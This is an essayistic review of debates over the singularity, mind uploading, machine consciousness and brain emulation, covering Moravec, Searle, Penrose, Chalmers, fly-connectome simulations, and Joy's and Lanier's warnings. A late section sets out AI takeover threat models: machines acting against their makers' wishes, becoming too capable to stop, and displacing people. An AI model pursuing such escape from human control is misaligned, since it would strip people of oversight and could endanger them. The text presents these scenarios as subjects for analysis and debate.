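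The singularity as Vinge defined it has not happened. AI does a growing share of the research that produces new AI, but people still direct that research, and no system surpasses them at everything. Vinge's forecast fails by his own standard if the singularity has not happened by the end of 2030.

Brain-emulation research continues, but it has not produced a working copy of any person's mind, so nobody can yet ask such a copy the questions that Proudfoot and Moravec disagree about.

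### Which forecasts the comparison helped to judge

A reader who dismissed every forecast that sounded religious would have wrongly rejected forecasts of cheap brain-scale computing and of machines that can converse, write programs and prove new theorems. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, later wrote on his blog The Technium that the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover was "more akin to a religious belief". He said it rested on five assumptions with no basis in evidence, including that people can make human intelligence in silicon.

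Much evidence now supports that assumption. Another of Kelly's objections has held up better. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Technology that proves theorems does still have trouble with housework. This objection is about the nature of intelligence and doesn't depend on a likeness to religion.

The comparison with religion was much more useful for promises of personal immortality. It gave readers good reason to doubt that they would live to be uploaded, that future machines would bring back the dead, or that posthuman life would be blissful. These promises most closely resembled religious ones and had the weakest engineering behind them. Human uploading may still be possible, but Kurzweil's timetable partly depended on his forecast that the brain would be understood within twenty years, which has already failed.

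Moravec's prediction of household robots that could clean bathrooms was among the least successful of his dated forecasts. It has no counterpart in the Book of Revelation, so comparing his ideas to religion would not have warned readers about it. They would have done better to ask what he had measured. He based his hardware forecast on decades of prices, but he had no comparable calculation for household robots and no agreed standard for a faithful copy of a person.

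Vinge's forecast of runaway machine intelligence is harder to classify. It sounds apocalyptic, and he had no measurements showing that each improvement in intelligence would make the next one come faster. The failed-prophecy argument justified some initial doubt, but researchers can now study how much AI speeds up the work of building better AI, and their results should count for more than the forecast's resemblance to religion.

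## Whether a mind can be separated from its body

When Hayles asked how anyone could believe that mind could be separated from body, she was raising several questions at once:

1. Can a machine without a human body be intelligent?
2. Can engineers simulate a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as its owner would?
3. Would that simulation be conscious?
4. Would it be the same person?

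A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A chess program can play brilliantly without resembling any person. A perfect simulation of a woman might act exactly as she does and feel nothing, or it might feel everything she would feel and still be somebody else. Uploading as Moravec described it requires a yes to the last three questions, while the idea of machines as humanity's successors requires a yes only to the first.

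Hayles's claim that the details of thinking depend on the thinker's body bears mainly on the second and fourth questions. If she is right, a program that models only the brain will begin to differ from the patient once it runs in a metal body, and the more it differs, the harder it is to believe that the patient survived. Her claim matters much less to the first question, because she denied that embodiment separates humans, who can think, from machines that cannot. On the third, she doubted that consciousness would stay the same in a new medium but did not argue that a computer could not be conscious.

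### Moravec's paradox

Moravec thought bodies mattered, even though his surgeon throws the body away. He had spent years trying to get robots across cluttered rooms. In *Mind Children* he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because most people find algebra harder than walking.

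Moravec used evolution to explain why reasoning is easier to reproduce in a machine than perception and movement. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so a machine needs less to match them. In a passage that Penrose quotes, Moravec guessed that the sensory and motor parts of the brain might have "one million times the effective computational power" of the conscious part.

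Moravec therefore wanted machine minds to develop from the experiences of machine bodies. He imagined a household robot that records the circumstances in which things go well or badly and learns to anticipate them. If it vacuumed while people were using a room, they could say "bad!" a few times and it would learn to wait. Its designers would have to tune this learning carefully. As the robot traced trouble back to earlier events, its warnings would need to weaken, or they could grow into a crippling phobia. A later robot could imagine falling downstairs and learn to avoid the top step without ever having fallen.

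Moravec and Hayles agreed that bodies shape minds. Moravec regarded seeing and moving as very demanding kinds of computation, so he thought a robot or simulated body could replace the original. Hayles doubted that the mind would stay the same with any substitute so unlike a human body.

### Searle on digestion and chess

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He argued that even if computers one day did everything Kurzweil predicted, this would be irrelevant to whether they were conscious.

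Searle's main charge was that Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with duplicating it. A computer could simulate a stomach perfectly and still not digest a pizza. He thought the brain produces consciousness through particular biological processes, just as the stomach digests food, so a computer model of those processes would describe them without having the same effects.

Searle also adapted his Chinese Room to chess, because Kurzweil had emphasized Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. A man who has never heard of chess could win games by looking up symbols in a good enough rule book, without knowing he was playing anything. Searle concluded that running a chess program is not enough for a computer to understand chess.

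A critic can accept the point about pizza but deny that minds are like stomachs, because simulating some processes reproduces them. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, since addition depends on how the steps relate to one another and not on what carries them out. The dispute is largely about whether consciousness is more like digestion or addition.

Searle answered that even a real calculator adds only in the sense that people interpret its changing voltages as numbers, just as a piece of paper is a dollar only because people treat it as one. Consciousness cannot depend on an interpreter, since a person in pain is in pain whatever anyone else thinks. But the laptop's electrical changes cause one another in a definite order whether or not anyone observes them, and a defender of machine consciousness can say that this causal order matters for consciousness.

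Searle admitted that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, was not conscious. He also saw no objection in principle to a conscious artificial brain made of something other than neurons, provided it duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness. But he said scientists had very little idea how the brain does this, so he could not offer engineers a test of whether they had succeeded. His argument gives good reason not to infer consciousness from computing power or from a machine's descriptions of itself, but weaker reason to think that a detailed copy of a brain would be unconscious.

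### Penrose's three positions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He complained that Moravec took one controversial view of the mind for granted, and set out two others that a reasonable person might hold.

| | Could a computer do everything a person does? | Would it be conscious? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
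| Strong AI, Moravec's view | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines eventually surpass people |
| Searle's view | Yes | No | Machines that feel nothing could take over |
| Penrose's view | No | No | People continue to supply understanding and direction |

The middle row describes the most alarming case. If Searle was right and people followed Moravec's advice, they would give up their own bodies and hand the planet to robots with no inner life. Moravec's hope that the machines would be humanity's children depends heavily on the machines being conscious.

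Penrose held the third view, which he had defended in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Some mathematical questions have a definite answer in every case, but no single program can work out all the answers. One example is whether a given program will ever stop. Penrose suggested that the physical laws at work in a conscious brain might also be impossible to compute, in which case no ordinary computer could imitate the brain adequately.

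Penrose's best-known argument for this uses a theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to take any consistent set of rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic and construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose thought that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, and so must be doing more than following rules. The usual objection is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people know this about whatever rules their own brains follow. Penrose developed his case in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Moravec (1995) noted in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* that the book sums up some two hundred pages of the argument in an imaginary conversation between a human and an advanced robot.

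Penrose predicted that computers would never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, the field from which he drew his examples of human insight. He could still say that they find proofs without understanding them, but that would bring him closer to Searle's position that behaviour is no guide to understanding. The systems' success does not show that a computer can imitate every process in a brain, so his suggestion about physics remains possible, though it is needed to explain fewer human abilities than in 1990.

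Penrose also objected to Moravec's claim that the robots of the day were on a level with spiders. He pointed out that a spider's nervous system is specialised for a spider's life, while a general-purpose computer that could do the same work could do vastly more in other respects, so "equivalence" was a misleading word. He asked, too, how Moravec could explain why a millionth of the brain's computation was conscious when the rest was not. The question is awkward for Moravec because his own estimate implies that an enormous amount of computation can go on without any awareness.

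### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Functionalists define a mental state by the part it plays in a person's life. On this view, pain is any state that injuries typically cause and that makes people wince, complain and look for relief, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. Searle's digestion example directly challenges functionalism. The best-known reply, by David Chalmers, uses a thought experiment like Moravec's operation, but Chalmers used it to argue about consciousness, while Moravec wanted to make survival seem plausible.

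Chalmers gave the argument in 1995 and again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so her brain's overall organisation never changes, and neither does anything she says or does. She is looking at a red apple throughout. Suppose also that the finished silicon brain would have no experience at all. Her experience must then have disappeared in one of two ways:

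- It vanished suddenly, which means that replacing a single neuron among billions turned full consciousness into none.
- It faded gradually, which means that at some stage she saw only a dull pink but still sincerely believed, and said, that she saw bright red.

Chalmers thought it implausible that her experience would vanish suddenly, since nothing else in nature suggests that one neuron could make such a difference. If it faded gradually, she would be completely wrong about her own experience even though she was attentive and reasoning normally. He found this hard to believe too, and concluded that her experience would most probably stay the same.

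Penrose had already suggested something like the second possibility in his review. He thought that as Moravec's surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would remain to notice the loss, and her awareness might pass away. People with some kinds of brain damage do fail to notice that they have gone blind, but changes in how their brains work explain the mistake. Chalmers's case has no such explanation because everything works as before.

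In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient who finds herself going blind during such an operation and tries to say so, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replied that her horrified thoughts would need some basis in her brain's organisation, which cannot provide one because it is the same as when she was calmly looking at the object.

The argument makes it harder to deny that a sufficiently faithful replacement would be conscious, but it does not prove it, because someone may accept that a person could be badly wrong about her experience. Searle answered a similar argument in his 1999 review. Kurzweil had pointed to cochlear implants, which already do part of the ear's work, and asked what would prevent surgeons from replacing the whole brain bit by bit. Searle said that an implant duplicates the tissue's effects on its neighbours, so Kurzweil,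 in relying on implants, gives up his claim that only the computation matters. Even if such implants preserved consciousness, a program on a computer beside the bed might not. Chalmers thinks it would, provided the computer's parts affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did.

### One original and two copies

Even a conscious copy might not be the patient. Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Ruth on Monday without harming her. It starts one copy of her mind in Boston and another in Denver, each in a body like hers. Both copies remember arriving at the clinic, and both are sure they are Ruth. If having the right pattern is enough to be Ruth, then:

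1. Ruth is the Boston copy.
2. Ruth is the Denver copy.
3. Therefore the Boston copy is the Denver copy.

The conclusion is false, because by Tuesday the Boston copy has heard bad news that the Denver copy has not, and one person cannot both know something and not know it. At least one of the first two statements must be wrong, but nothing about the copies gives a reason to reject only one. The simplest solution is to reject both and say that Ruth is still the woman at the clinic. But if a copy is not Ruth while she is alive, it is hard to see how the clinic could make it Ruth by killing her.

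Moravec's comparison of a person to a message removes the contradiction. The Boston and Denver copies are then two instances of one Ruth, and the two statements no longer mean that Ruth is one particular individual. Moravec wrote cheerfully of a traveller who sends her mind to a neutron star while the original stays active at home, leaving two versions of her with different memories of the trip.

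If a clinic made two copies of a woman, one in Boston and one in Denver, and offered to kill her at the moment they woke, Moravec's view implies that nobody would be lost. She would probably not find this comforting, because she would not have either copy's experiences. Moravec dismissed such reluctance as a leftover habit, but it could equally well be evidence that people care about something his view leaves out.

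The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a compromise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that Ruth cannot be identical with both copies, but argued that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and character connected to hers in the right way, which can be true of two people as well as one. This is close to the argument Moravec needed, but people who accept it have to stop caring whether they themselves will be there. Parfit found this liberating, though many of his readers did not.

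If he made a million copies of himself, Searle asked, which of them could vote, who would own his house, and whom would his spouse be married to? A legislature could settle these practical questions by decree, for instance by giving the house to the oldest body. But Ruth could not learn from such a rule what to expect when she is scanned.

Moravec's slow surgery has the same problem, even though there is never a second patient. It also makes a copy and destroys the original, one thin layer at a time. The old cells in each layer keep reacting to signals until the surgeon cuts them out, so if the surgeon left every layer in place, the operation would end with a complete living brain in the skull and a complete program in the computer. Someone who thinks continuity of consciousness is enough for survival can accept this, but anyone who would refuse a single scan followed by an injection has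 less reason to feel safe having the surgery than Moravec supposed.

### Simulated flies

Whether anyone could build a faithful simulation of a brain is an empirical question. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, where Searle used one name for both. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

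They illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would remember the event or say that it could not. Moravec hoped to replace people with portable computers that had observed them for a lifetime, and these would have the same weakness.

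Researchers have made the most progress with the fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of one adult female. They started from electron microscope images of very thin slices, used software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and had scientists and volunteers correct the mistakes. The finished diagram has 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that correcting the first version took 33 person-years.

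A wiring diagram is static, so to simulate the brain's activity, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 of the neurons as the simplest kind of cell that fires. Each model cell rests at −52 millivolts, adds up the signals it receives, and fires if they raise its voltage to −45. All the cells have identical properties. The number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

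They then switched on the neurons that detect sugar. In every run, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis fired. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons with a poorly understood function would suppress feeding. When the researchers activated those neurons with light in living flies, the flies were less willing to feed on weak sugar solution.

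Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates how good the model is, because many of the predictions came from a test of 106 types of neuron, and activating most of these in real flies does not move the proboscis. Someone who predicted "no movement" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with such crude cells.

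The model fails where a real neuron works by silencing others that are already active, because its cells never fire unless something stimulates them. It also failed on a neuron that seems to release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse. Shiu and colleagues left these out, along with the shapes of the cells and the fly's internal state, such as hunger. For a simple reflex, Minsky was largely right that most of a brain's detail makes no difference. But several of the omitted features are ways in which a body influences a brain, which is consistent with Hayles's argument that the body's influence reaches every level of thought.

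### A worm that walks like a fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had put a fly brain in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete emulation was producing several behaviours. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats.

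Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's model to an existing model of fly vision and a published virtual body with 87 joints. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, but the team read the activity of only a few and chose by hand how much each should affect speed or turning. Separate controllers, which had already learned to imitate walking flies, moved the legs. The virtual fly barely learns, and the visual signals had so little effect on its behaviour that the company called them "decorative".

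Soon afterwards, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* how little such a performance proves. They connected a virtual fly body to the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs.

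The result walked like a fly. Worms wriggle rather than walk, so the worm's wiring can hardly have encoded walking, and the team thought a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. All the learning happened in the artificial network between the worm and the legs. Philip Shiu, by then head of engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

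The experiment is relevant to Moravec's surgeon, who judges whether a program is faithful to brain tissue by comparing their signals. This test is much stricter than watching something walk, because it covers every signal that leaves a thin layer of brain, but it covers only the signals that occur during surgery. A program could match the patient's brain perfectly throughout the operation and still go wrong the first time she argued with her sister or tried to learn the piano.

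The body models are improving. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Google and the Janelia Research Campus published in September 2026. Unlike the 2024 map, it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Enthusiasts soon produced demonstrations of the fly "playing" video games. Mineault examined those whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration's author admitted that the fly had been trained on a single music track and hardly used what it saw.

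Two months later, at a neuroscience conference in Washington, a Janelia team presented a more careful attempt. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed a pattern of activity like that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn. This is better evidence than lifelike walking alone, because the team compared neural activity as well as leg movements. However, it covers only steering and walking, not other things flies do, such as courting, fighting and remembering.

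Another result favours Hayles's argument. A study published in *Nature* in June 2026 mapped how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, and found many local circuits that combine to coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If the same is true of people, a surgeon who copies only the brain will miss part of what controls behaviour. Engineers could copy that part too, but the job would be larger than the one Moravec described.

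### From flies to people

The table shows how far synapse-level mapping has progressed. The male fly figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and the mouse and human figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Neurons | Part of the nervous system | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | All of it | Complete |
| Female fruit fly (2024) | 139,255 | Brain | Complete |
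| Male fruit fly (2026) | Over 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord | Complete |
| Mouse (2025) | About 120,000 | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | A small fraction |
| Human (2024) | About 16,000 cells | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | 104 neurons |

The piece of mouse cortex is the size of a grain of sand. It has fewer neurons than a fly's brain, but software detected 523 million synapses in it, nearly ten times as many as in the fly's. The map covers only a fragment of the mouse's brain, so it reproduces no behaviour and could not hold a mouse's memories.

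Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 100 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion. The images alone would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion trillion bytes. Minsky's compact disc was supposed to hold only what a person remembers, and engineers can compress the images a great deal. Still, the difference in size between the disc and the images gives some idea of how much engineers would have to record before they knew what to leave out.

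A brain map also shows structure but not activity. Nobody has yet recorded the individual pulses of at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording the rest at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to use small animals to find rules for inferring what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then apply those rules to larger brains. They say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

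Computing power is not the main obstacle to uploading, though Moravec thought it decisive. A neuron-by-neuron model of a mouse brain needs about 100 trillion operations per second, which one modern chip can supply, though it lacks the memory to hold the model. Moravec gave the same figure in 1998 for an entire human mind, but he assumed efficient programs rather than simulating every neuron. An uploader cannot use such programs without knowing which details make the patient who she is.

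The report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the field might move much faster with more money. The evidence so far supports a cautious yes to the second question for a few behaviours of a fly, but it doesn't support any answer for a person.

### Minds made from text

Language models provide more decisive evidence on the first question. They reason, write programs and prove theorems without a human body, and none of them needed a simulated one to stay sane, as Moravec thought an uploaded person would. Anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological body, or a childhood spent physically exploring the world, has to explain how language models can do these things.

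Scholars who argue that knowledge depends on having a body can best explain the success of language models by pointing to the text the models learned from, which was written by people who had been hungry, burned their fingers and carried heavy shopping. Much of this experience leaves traces in words. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that red is more like orange than like blue, and a language model can learn it in the same way. If text preserves much of what people learn through their bodies, a model's success shows only that each new mind need not acquire this knowledge first-hand, not that bodies were unnecessary to it.

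In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any person by starting with only the rules and playing against itself. Its skill drew on neither human games nor a human body. But board games are small and exact, and their rules determine who has won. A much stronger test would be a program that had to discover physics or friendship without human text or a body of its own, and nobody has built one.

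Moravec's paradox has held up fairly well, since machines have mastered reasoning but still struggle with housework. Moravec had expected reasoning programs to get their intuitions from a robot's simulator of the world, but language models learned a good deal of common sense from text.

Language models provide almost no evidence on the other three questions. They learn from the writings of millions of people, so they are not copies of any one person. They can describe feelings fluently, but any system that had learned from so much human talk about feelings would do the same, whether or not it had feelings. Searle made a similar point in 1999 about a computer that prints "I am conscious".

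### Hayles on language models

In *Inside the Mind of an AI*, Hayles argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 represents words through their relations to other words and has no experience of the things they refer to, which makes the link between its texts and the world fragile. GPT-3 cannot check whether a stove is hot, as a person writing about one could. She still thought that critics should read its texts as meaningful and not dismiss them as noise.

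Her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) goes further and proposes what she calls an integrated cognitive framework, which covers bacteria, plants, animals, people and some artificial intelligence. It builds on *Unthought* (2017), where she defined cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning. Cognition in this sense does not require consciousness, so a bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies, and a computer program can too.

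In 1999 she mainly criticised the belief that information could exist without a body, but she now pays much more attention to what different kinds of mind have in common. She still thinks embodiment matters, since a bacterium, a person and a data centre are all physical things that deal with their surroundings in different ways. In her view, a language model's cognition differs in kind from ours because its body and history do.

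In her later work, she therefore clearly answers yes to the first question, which she had never really disputed, but she doesn't support Moravec on the fourth. If the differences between a nervous system and a computer matter as much as she thinks, people can live and work with intelligent machines, but a woman who moved into one would not stay the same. Moravec also expected the woman to change, but gradually and by choice, after waking up as herself.

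## Whether the ideology reading helps in judging the danger of AI

A machine can be dangerous without being conscious or a copy of anyone. Vinge's worry that people would fail to control superhuman machines would therefore stand even if nobody ever uploaded a mind.

Critics who treat machine transcendence as an ideology usually object to worries about dangerous AI for two reasons. They say that talk of machine successors, hopeful or fearful, draws attention away from harm that computers already do, such as when a badly made program refuses someone a loan. They also say that it flatters the people who build the machines, by making their companies seem powerful enough to end the world. People who take the danger seriously answer that a machine with its own goals could do great damage regardless of what the people who predicted it wanted, and that scholars who explained the idea as a myth did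 not examine the danger.

For machines to replace people as Moravec expected, four things have to happen:

1. People build machines that carry out long tasks without supervision.
2. Some of these machines do things their makers did not want.
3. The machines become too capable for people to stop.
4. They learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help.

The first three steps would be enough for a disaster. An account of where the successor picture came from helps in judging the danger only if it gives a reason to doubt one of the steps or shows that worrying about them does harm.

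### Joy reads Moravec

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that usually promoted new technology, published a long warning by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) treated the machines that Moravec expected to succeed humans as a literal threat to human life.

Joy's worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Ray Kurzweil joined him and John Searle. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy grew more uneasy when he read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Even if Searle was right, robots could still compete with people for land and electricity.

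The passage that troubled Joy most describes a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions because they decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complicated for people, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide, even though nobody handed over power and no machine seized it. Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, and Kaczynski's crimes do not weaken the argument itself.

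Joy then found similar material in Moravec's *Robot*, which compares people to the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama joined the two continents, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all of these marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, by driving the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay. The comparison is loose, because the marsupials had not designed their rivals and could not tax them, as Moravec proposed that people do with robots. Some opossums also spread north, and their descendants now live in Canada.

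Joy's own argument rested on self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a molecular machine that copies itself could get out of control after a single mistake. Atomic bombs had also required rare materials and secret information, while the new technologies might require only knowledge. Joy rejected escaping into space and building defensive shields as solutions, and concluded that people should give up certain kinds of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that this would be hard to verify, because companies were doing most of the work and would want to protect their secrets.

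His argument was weakest on intelligent robots. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000, and called it "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a species of them. Yet he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software and microprocessors. He saw his long struggle to make software reliable as a reason for more fear, because people who overestimate their skill as designers would probably also overestimate their control over something far more powerful.

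In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technology but objected to giving up the research. The two men could see the same risk even though Kurzweil hoped to live for ever and Joy thought immortality was not worth the consequences.

### Whether society has brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of "tunnel vision" because they thought he saw the technology advancing quickly but not the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that would slow or redirect it.

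Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power, which they developed in a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat and light people's homes. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about a hundred, because protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and competing industries all got in the way. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and reluctant shoppers changed its prospects.

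Brown and Duguid argue that optimists and pessimists make the same mistake when they predict the future from the technology alone. Both count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. This is technology studies at its most useful, because the argument gives a reason to doubt that people would be unable to stop the machines, and it does not depend on knowing what Joy or Moravec secretly wanted.

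But civil nuclear power is a convenient example for them. Joy's example was the atomic bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos had feared a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany surrendered, and by 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Electricity companies that gave up on reactors could burn coal, while a government that gave up warheads had to trust its enemy to do the same. Advanced AI resembles both cases, since companies sell it to customers who can refuse it, and governments want it to gain an advantage over their rivals.

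Some of the opposition to nuclear power also came late. Brown and Duguid count the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among the people who slowed the industry, but it took accidents to alarm them. People can learn from accidents only if enough of them survive. Joy had made this point about Churchill's remark that Americans do the right thing after trying everything else. He thought that with the technologies he was discussing, people who waited that long might lose the chance to do the right thing at all.

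Brown and Duguid were more persuasive about the cost of false alarms. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would double every twenty-five years, while the food supply would grow only by a fixed amount in the same time. Over two centuries, or eight such periods, this gives:

- Population: 2⁸ = 256 times as large
- Food: 1 + 8 = 9 times as large

Contrary to Malthus's forecast, food production kept pace as the world's population grew about sixfold. But the forecast helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. If people exaggerate the danger from machines, they may similarly accept surveillance or the loss of civil liberties that they would otherwise resist.

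Brown and Duguid also suggested that warnings like Malthus's can prevent what they predict, because a society that hears them can act. This weakens the argument from failed prophecies, since avoiding a disaster after a warning doesn't show that the warning was foolish.

Brown and Duguid's remarks about machines have dated badly. They thought that robots could not learn significantly, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, gave it a zero. They wrote that artificial life would be no threat at least until it could enter a debate, take a class or "survive a committee meeting". Language models now debate fluently, and software agents work in large teams. The argument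 about brakes still holds, but Brown and Duguid had relied partly on machines being too limited to test those brakes.

### Bad software as protection

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that his colleagues had turned computing into a dogma. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called it "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
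2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will make computer systems better as well as quicker.
6. Computers will soon overwhelm people and transform life and matter, perhaps around 2020.

The first two beliefs are close to the assumptions that Hayles had criticised a year earlier. Lanier called artificial intelligence a belief system instead of a technology, much as Hayles or Noble might have. But he also had a technical objection to the sixth belief, and he asked readers to judge that objection separately from his views on the other beliefs.

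He objected that software was not improving the way hardware was. It was "brittle", meaning it broke before it bent. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index all his files. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight to do the same job. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work is proportional to the square of the number of files, someone with ten times as many files needs a hundred times as much work, so a computer fifty times faster takes twice as long.

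Lanier doubted that a program could escape this by rewriting itself, because in every example he knew, the part of a system that could change fast could not change very much. Germs, for instance, quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity just as the robots were about to take over.

Unreliable software therefore frightened Joy, who imagined it running powerful machines, but reassured Lanier, who imagined it would prevent anyone from building them. Lanier's reassurance holds only while the machines work too poorly to be worth using, because a system that works well enough for people to trust it with important jobs can still fail badly in one of them.

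Lanier published the essay on Edge, a website where scientists and writers answered one another. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes two of the replies. The historian George Dyson recalled von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, and argued that bad code was bringing the digital world to life. He thought a mess of crashing programs and obsolete subroutines encouraged the tolerance of errors that had served living things well. The comparison is suggestive, but Dyson did not show that crashing programs were becoming more capable.

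The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the totalists were hopelessly wrong or feared that they might succeed. Either charge is coherent, but people can ignore an impossible project, whereas they ought to stop a dangerous one. Dennett suggested that Lanier's best position lay in between, that the totalists were wrong about what they would create but would probably create something else that was evil. He also warned Lanier about admirers who, like Weizenbaum's, would enjoy an attack on computers without understanding computers.

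Lanier's example of credit ratings fits this middle position. Americans sometimes borrowed money they did not need because the programs that rated their credit rewarded borrowing. He argued that people were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart. A false belief in intelligent machines can do harm in this way, and a critic who shows that people defer to a bad program has found a real danger, though a different one from Joy's.

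Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, diagnosed "engineer's pessimism". Specialists who struggle with today's difficulties, he argued, underestimate what their whole field will achieve. In 1985 biochemists had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. Kurzweil thought software was improving too, though more slowly than hardware. He estimated that the productivity of programmers doubled every six years and the value for money of processors every year. Over thirty years, this gives:

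- Programmers: 2⁵ = 32 times as productive
- Processors: 2³⁰, or about a billion times as much computing for the money

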